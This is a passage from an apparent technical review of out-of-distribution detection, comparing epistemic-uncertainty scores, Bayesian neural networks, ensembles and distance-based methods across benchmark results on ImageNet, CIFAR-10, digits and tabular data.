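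Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a mathematical reason for the mismatch. The best possible score for separating the two groups is the likelihood ratio

$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}$$

The best score for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is the ratio of an input's probability density among OOD inputs to its density among familiar ones. For any given rate of false alarms, no other score catches more OOD inputs. This ratio does not involve the labels, whereas mutual information estimates how much better we could predict the label if we knew the true weights. The ratio also depends on which OOD inputs will turn up, which can't be learned from familiar training data.

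Knowing the training distribution perfectly would not be enough either. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ and OOD inputs follow $\mathcal{N}(2, 1)$. The likelihood ratio rises with $x$, so the best score is $x$ itself, with an AUROC of 0.92. Scoring inputs by how improbable they are under $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ lowers the AUROC to 0.86. An input at $-3$ gets a high score because it is rare among familiar inputs, although it is even rarer among OOD inputs.

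### Flagging only likely errors

One possible reply to Li and colleagues is that a monitor may only need to flag the inputs that the network is likely to get wrong, rather than every OOD input. By this standard, it is correct to flag an ambiguous ImageNet photograph, because the network may well mislabel it, and to accept a car photographed at night if the network still recognises it. The AUROC of 0.6 is then much less worrying, because it counts sensible warnings about ambiguous images as mistakes.

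The reply works well for covariate shift, where the correct label is still among the network's options. Li and colleagues themselves argue that we usually want networks to handle noisy images or images from another hospital, not just flag them. They tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain on a chosen set of out-of-distribution images. This training improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%.

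This applies to one of their own tests, which used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It failed to flag as unfamiliar 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting a pair is a mistake only if the model labels it wrongly.

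The reply fails for new classes. The car-and-truck network mislabels every dog, so a monitor for errors should flag them all, but it misses many because the network is confident about them. The OOD images that the 14 classifiers missed were also errors that a monitor should have flagged, since none of those images belonged to an ImageNet class.

Paplhám and colleagues work out which score an error monitor should use. Let $A(x)$ be the expected loss of the best possible predictor and $E(x)$ the extra loss of the actual one. To minimise the average loss on accepted inputs, the monitor should rank inputs by $A + E$. To minimise only the avoidable loss, it should rank them by $E$. If the user limits both, the best score is

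$$(1 - \lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \lambda \le 1$$

These are the true losses, which a network can only estimate. For the dog, the true loss is high but the estimate is low.

They also compared 14 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 images. About 50 people had labelled each image, and their labels gave an estimate of the true label probabilities. Ranking the methods by how well they identified avoidable loss gave a largely different order from ranking them by OOD detection. Some methods ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. A good result on OOD detection is therefore weak evidence that a method will identify avoidable loss on familiar inputs.

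### More data and larger networks

The 14 classifiers were ordinary networks, so their results do not show whether epistemic uncertainty would do better. Li and colleagues tested this by using a Laplace approximation to fit a Bayesian last layer on features from an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet. The model classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the posterior contracted and detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary last layer. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty cannot be the right quantity for detecting OOD inputs, because with unlimited data it would vanish while such inputs would still exist.

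Under the confidence formula from Kristiadi and colleagues, more training data can shrink the confidence gap between familiar and OOD inputs. Suppose one input of each kind has a mean score of 3, with variances across the sampled networks of 1 for the familiar input and 10 for the OOD input. The network's confidence is 0.93 on the familiar input and 0.79 on the OOD one. With 100 times as much data, the variances fall to about 0.01 and 0.1, and the confidences become 0.952 and 0.950. Ordinary differences in mean score between images would easily hide such a small gap.

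But the epistemic variance is still ten times higher at the OOD input. If more data reduce it by the same factor everywhere, its ranking of the inputs does not change, and neither does its AUROC. Li and colleagues illustrate the effect using the highest class probability, which combines both kinds of uncertainty, so their experiment is good evidence that total uncertainty gets worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the posterior contracts, but weaker evidence about the epistemic term alone. For some weights, such as those for an input that is constant in training, the posterior does not contract at all. More data then increase the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

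Earlier experiments had found that epistemic uncertainty could fail even with little data. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers, and similar networks with Monte Carlo dropout. They varied the number of hidden units and training images. They expected larger networks to disagree more, because a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, larger networks disagreed less. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was lowest in large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to be highest.

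The next test used photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs for the CIFAR-10 networks. The AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot of data. In both cases, disagreement between networks was higher on familiar photographs than on house numbers, so reversing the scores would have improved detection. Large networks trained on a lot of data detected the house numbers well. For the digit networks, disagreement was higher on pictures of clothing, the OOD inputs, than on digits at every size.

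*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes an explanation for why ensemble members disagree less when the networks are large. If we divide an ensemble into random groups of $M$ networks and average the predictions within each group, the variance between the group averages is about $1/M$ of the variance between individual networks. For example, four networks that give a class probabilities of 0.99, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01 disagree strongly, but if each 0.99 is paired with a 0.01, both pairs average 0.5 and the disagreement disappears. Kirsch suggests that a wide network does something similar internally because each layer sums over many units, so an ensemble of wide networks would behave like an ensemble of ensembles.

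Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of different sizes and used the disagreement between groups to detect images of house numbers. The AUROC declined modestly as the groups grew, which Kirsch attributes to the groups disagreeing less. But larger groups also meant fewer groups, and disagreement between two groups of 12 is a much noisier estimate than disagreement between 24 single networks, which could account for some of the decline. On handwritten digits, the AUROC rose slightly with wider networks, even though they disagreed less on both familiar and OOD images.

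Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by switching off different sets of its weights. These networks showed much of the disagreement found among separately trained networks in an ensemble, but the entropy of their average prediction detected OOD images less well than the entropy of the wide network's own prediction. These results are consistent with Kirsch's explanation, but also with others.

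Rügamer's later analysis shows that networks can also agree far from the training data because they have all learned the true function. If a network with one hidden layer has exactly the right size for that function, unlimited data rule out every network that doesn't compute it. The agreement is then justified, but a detector that relies on disagreement would still miss every OOD input.

More recent tests have not reproduced the worst failures of standard ensembles and dropout. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, using full training sets and much larger networks than Fellaji and Pennerath did. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout were well above chance on both datasets. An ensemble whose members share most of their layers was near chance on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of about 0.5, but reached 0.68 to 0.73 on ImageNet. These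 results do not cover large networks trained on little data, where Fellaji and Pennerath found the hole was deepest.

### Small training sets

The best recent evidence for BNNs comes from tests with small training sets. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained BNNs and ordinary networks on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 handwritten digits, and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The BNNs used mean-field inference and sampled 500 networks for each prediction. The networks trained on digits were tested on four OOD datasets, including clothing and other alphabets, and those trained on photographs were tested on four, including house numbers and textures.

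They calculated most scores in both an ordinary and a Bayesian version. The simplest is the entropy of the class probabilities. Another is the highest raw score, meaning the largest output before the network turns its scores into probabilities, which the Bayesian version averages over the sampled networks. They also measured distances between the raw scores of a new image and those of the training images. The plain version is the distance $d$ to the $k$-th nearest training image. The adjusted version uses the distances $d_c$ to the $k$-th nearest image in each class $c$:

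$$d + \min_c d_c - \text{average of the other } d_c$$

An image at distance 2 from one class and 10 from all the others scores $2 + 2 - 10 = -6$. An image at distance 6 from every class scores $6 + 6 - 6 = 6$, so the adjustment flags images that do not clearly belong to any class.

The table gives the average AUROC over the four OOD datasets:

| Score | Digits (1,000 images): ordinary | Digits: BNN | Photographs (5,000 images): ordinary | Photographs: BNN |
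|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (total uncertainty for the BNN) | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.905 | 0.912 |
| Mutual information | – | 0.904 | – | 0.687 |
| Highest raw score | 0.504 | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Distance | 0.854 | 0.865 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| Adjusted distance | 0.870 | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.909 |

The Bayesian version was better in seven of the eight direct comparisons. The advantage was large for digits but small for photographs, where both networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. Pre-training may already provide most of what the Bayesian version adds.

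The BNN's higher accuracy cannot fully explain why it detected OOD images better than the ordinary network. The BNN classified 95% of the digits correctly, against 88% for the ordinary network. But with 5,000 digits, the two were almost equally accurate (97.9% and 97.0%), and the average AUROC for entropy was still 0.96 for the BNN and 0.79 for the ordinary network.

Over the same range, the AUROC of the BNN's mutual information rose from 0.87 with 500 training digits to 0.95 with 5,000. This is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found, so more data do not always make a Bayesian detector worse. But 5,000 images is still a small training set, and the trend could reverse with much more data.

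Raina and Schmah also set a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images and measured the share of familiar images flagged at that threshold. They call this share FPR95, but Li and colleagues use the same name for the share of OOD images missed, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. With 1,000 training digits, the best Bayesian score flagged 20% of familiar digits, against 74% for the ordinary network's entropy. Even a 20% false alarm rate would be far too high for most uses.

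### Epistemic uncertainty compared with simpler scores

On the photographs, mutual information had by far the lowest AUROC in Raina and Schmah's comparison, 0.687 against 0.912 for the total entropy of the same BNN. For texture images, the figures were 0.56 and 0.97. Raina and Schmah attribute the low scores to the prior, a single Gaussian around the pre-trained value of each weight, and note that mutual information did well on digits with a more flexible prior. A prior centred on one set of weights could well keep the sampled networks too similar for their predictions to disagree. However, the two experiments also differed in their images, architecture and use of pre-training, so comparing them does not establish that the prior was the cause.

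Changing the measure of disagreement does not obviously help. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three epistemic measures, each derived from a different loss, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Mutual information separated familiar images from OOD images best. One of the other measures is zero whenever all the networks choose the same class, even if one gives it a probability of 0.55 and another 0.99, so it discards much of the disagreement. The paper warns that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift, since an AUROC reflects both the measure and the choice of OOD data.

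Hofman and colleagues' benchmark allows a broader comparison with ordinary networks. They scored each method by the epistemic measure from its original paper. "Near" OOD images come from new classes that resemble the familiar ones, and "far" images from classes that are less similar:

| Method | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
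| Ordinary network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Mean-field BNN | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Density of features | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |

The mean-field BNN was worse than the ordinary network in all four columns, though only by 0.001 on far ImageNet images. Dropout was worse than the ordinary network in three. Temperature scaling, which has no epistemic term, beat both in all four columns. The deep ensemble improved on the ordinary network in every column, but by only 0.006 on near ImageNet images. The ImageNet networks started from pre-trained weights, so ensemble members may have disagreed less than if they had been trained from scratch.

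The credal wrapper also uses an ensemble, but it keeps a set of possible class distributions instead of averaging the members' predictions. It did best in every column of the table, so how we summarise the networks' disagreement can matter about as much as whether we use several networks at all. Even its far ImageNet result of 0.828 would mean missing about 62% of OOD images at the 95% threshold, if the scores followed two Gaussians with equal variance.

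One distance score measures the density of the training images in a network's feature space. It beat the deep ensemble on far CIFAR-10 images and almost matched it on near ones, but it was the worst method in the table on near ImageNet images. A likely reason, given by Li and colleagues, is that a network can give similar features to classes it never needed to distinguish. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was only 0.537 because the network gave cats and dogs similar features.

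Even when the features do differ, a distance score does not identify which differences matter. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 0.10 on average. But they had to use the OOD images to find those directions, and the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

Distance scores therefore suit shifts that move an image away from the training data in feature space, such as the corruptions in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, where a tuned Mahalanobis score was best. For new classes that resemble old ones, distance scores are less reliable and ensembles are safer, though ensembles are only slightly better than an ordinary network. There is less reason to use the epistemic term alone, because total entropy from the same BNN was slightly better on digits and much better on photographs.

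### Tests on tables and batches

Tests on tabular data often use OOD inputs that are too easy to recognise. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) describes a model that builds its predictions from separate functions of one or a few inputs, with a distribution over those functions. On datasets about credit risk, breast cancer and customer turnover, the model detected OOD inputs much better than the alternatives. However, the 500 OOD rows came from MADELON, an unrelated artificial dataset, so the result is little help in judging whether a credit model would recognise applicants from a new country. The test also used the highest class probability as its score, so the results do not show whether the epistemic part of the uncertainty was useful.

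A monitor can also test whole batches of inputs instead of one at a time. Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much the active connections inside a BNN vary between sampled networks. For each input, their method has four steps:

1. Draw several networks from the posterior and run the input through each one.
2. In each layer, give every connection a strength, equal to the absolute value of its weight times the signal passing through it.
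3. Keep the strongest set of connections that links all the units without forming a loop, and sort their strengths.
4. Calculate the variance of these sorted lists across the networks, and average it over the layers.

They then compare the distribution of this number in a new batch with its distribution in a familiar batch. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly shuffle the inputs between the batches and recalculate the difference.

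Yeh and Yang trained small networks on three datasets (digits, clothing and house numbers) after shrinking all the images and converting them to greyscale. In their table of results, the test flagged the other datasets in all nine comparisons at the 5% significance level. The hardest case was a network trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a p-value of 0.026. Yeh and Yang describe this case as a failure in their text, which contradicts the table. They suggest that the network, which was only 70% accurate on house numbers, had not learned enough for the two sets of images to activate it differently. The test also nearly raised a false alarm on familiar clothing images, with a p-value of 0.053.

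Because the method uses information from inside the networks, it could in principle detect a shift even when all their predictions agree. The experiments do not show whether it does, because they do not compare it with mutual information or confidence on the same batches. Testing batches suits problems like a slowly drifting sensor, where no single reading looks unusual. It cannot identify a single unusual patient for a doctor, and with large enough batches it would also flag shifts too small to affect the predictions.
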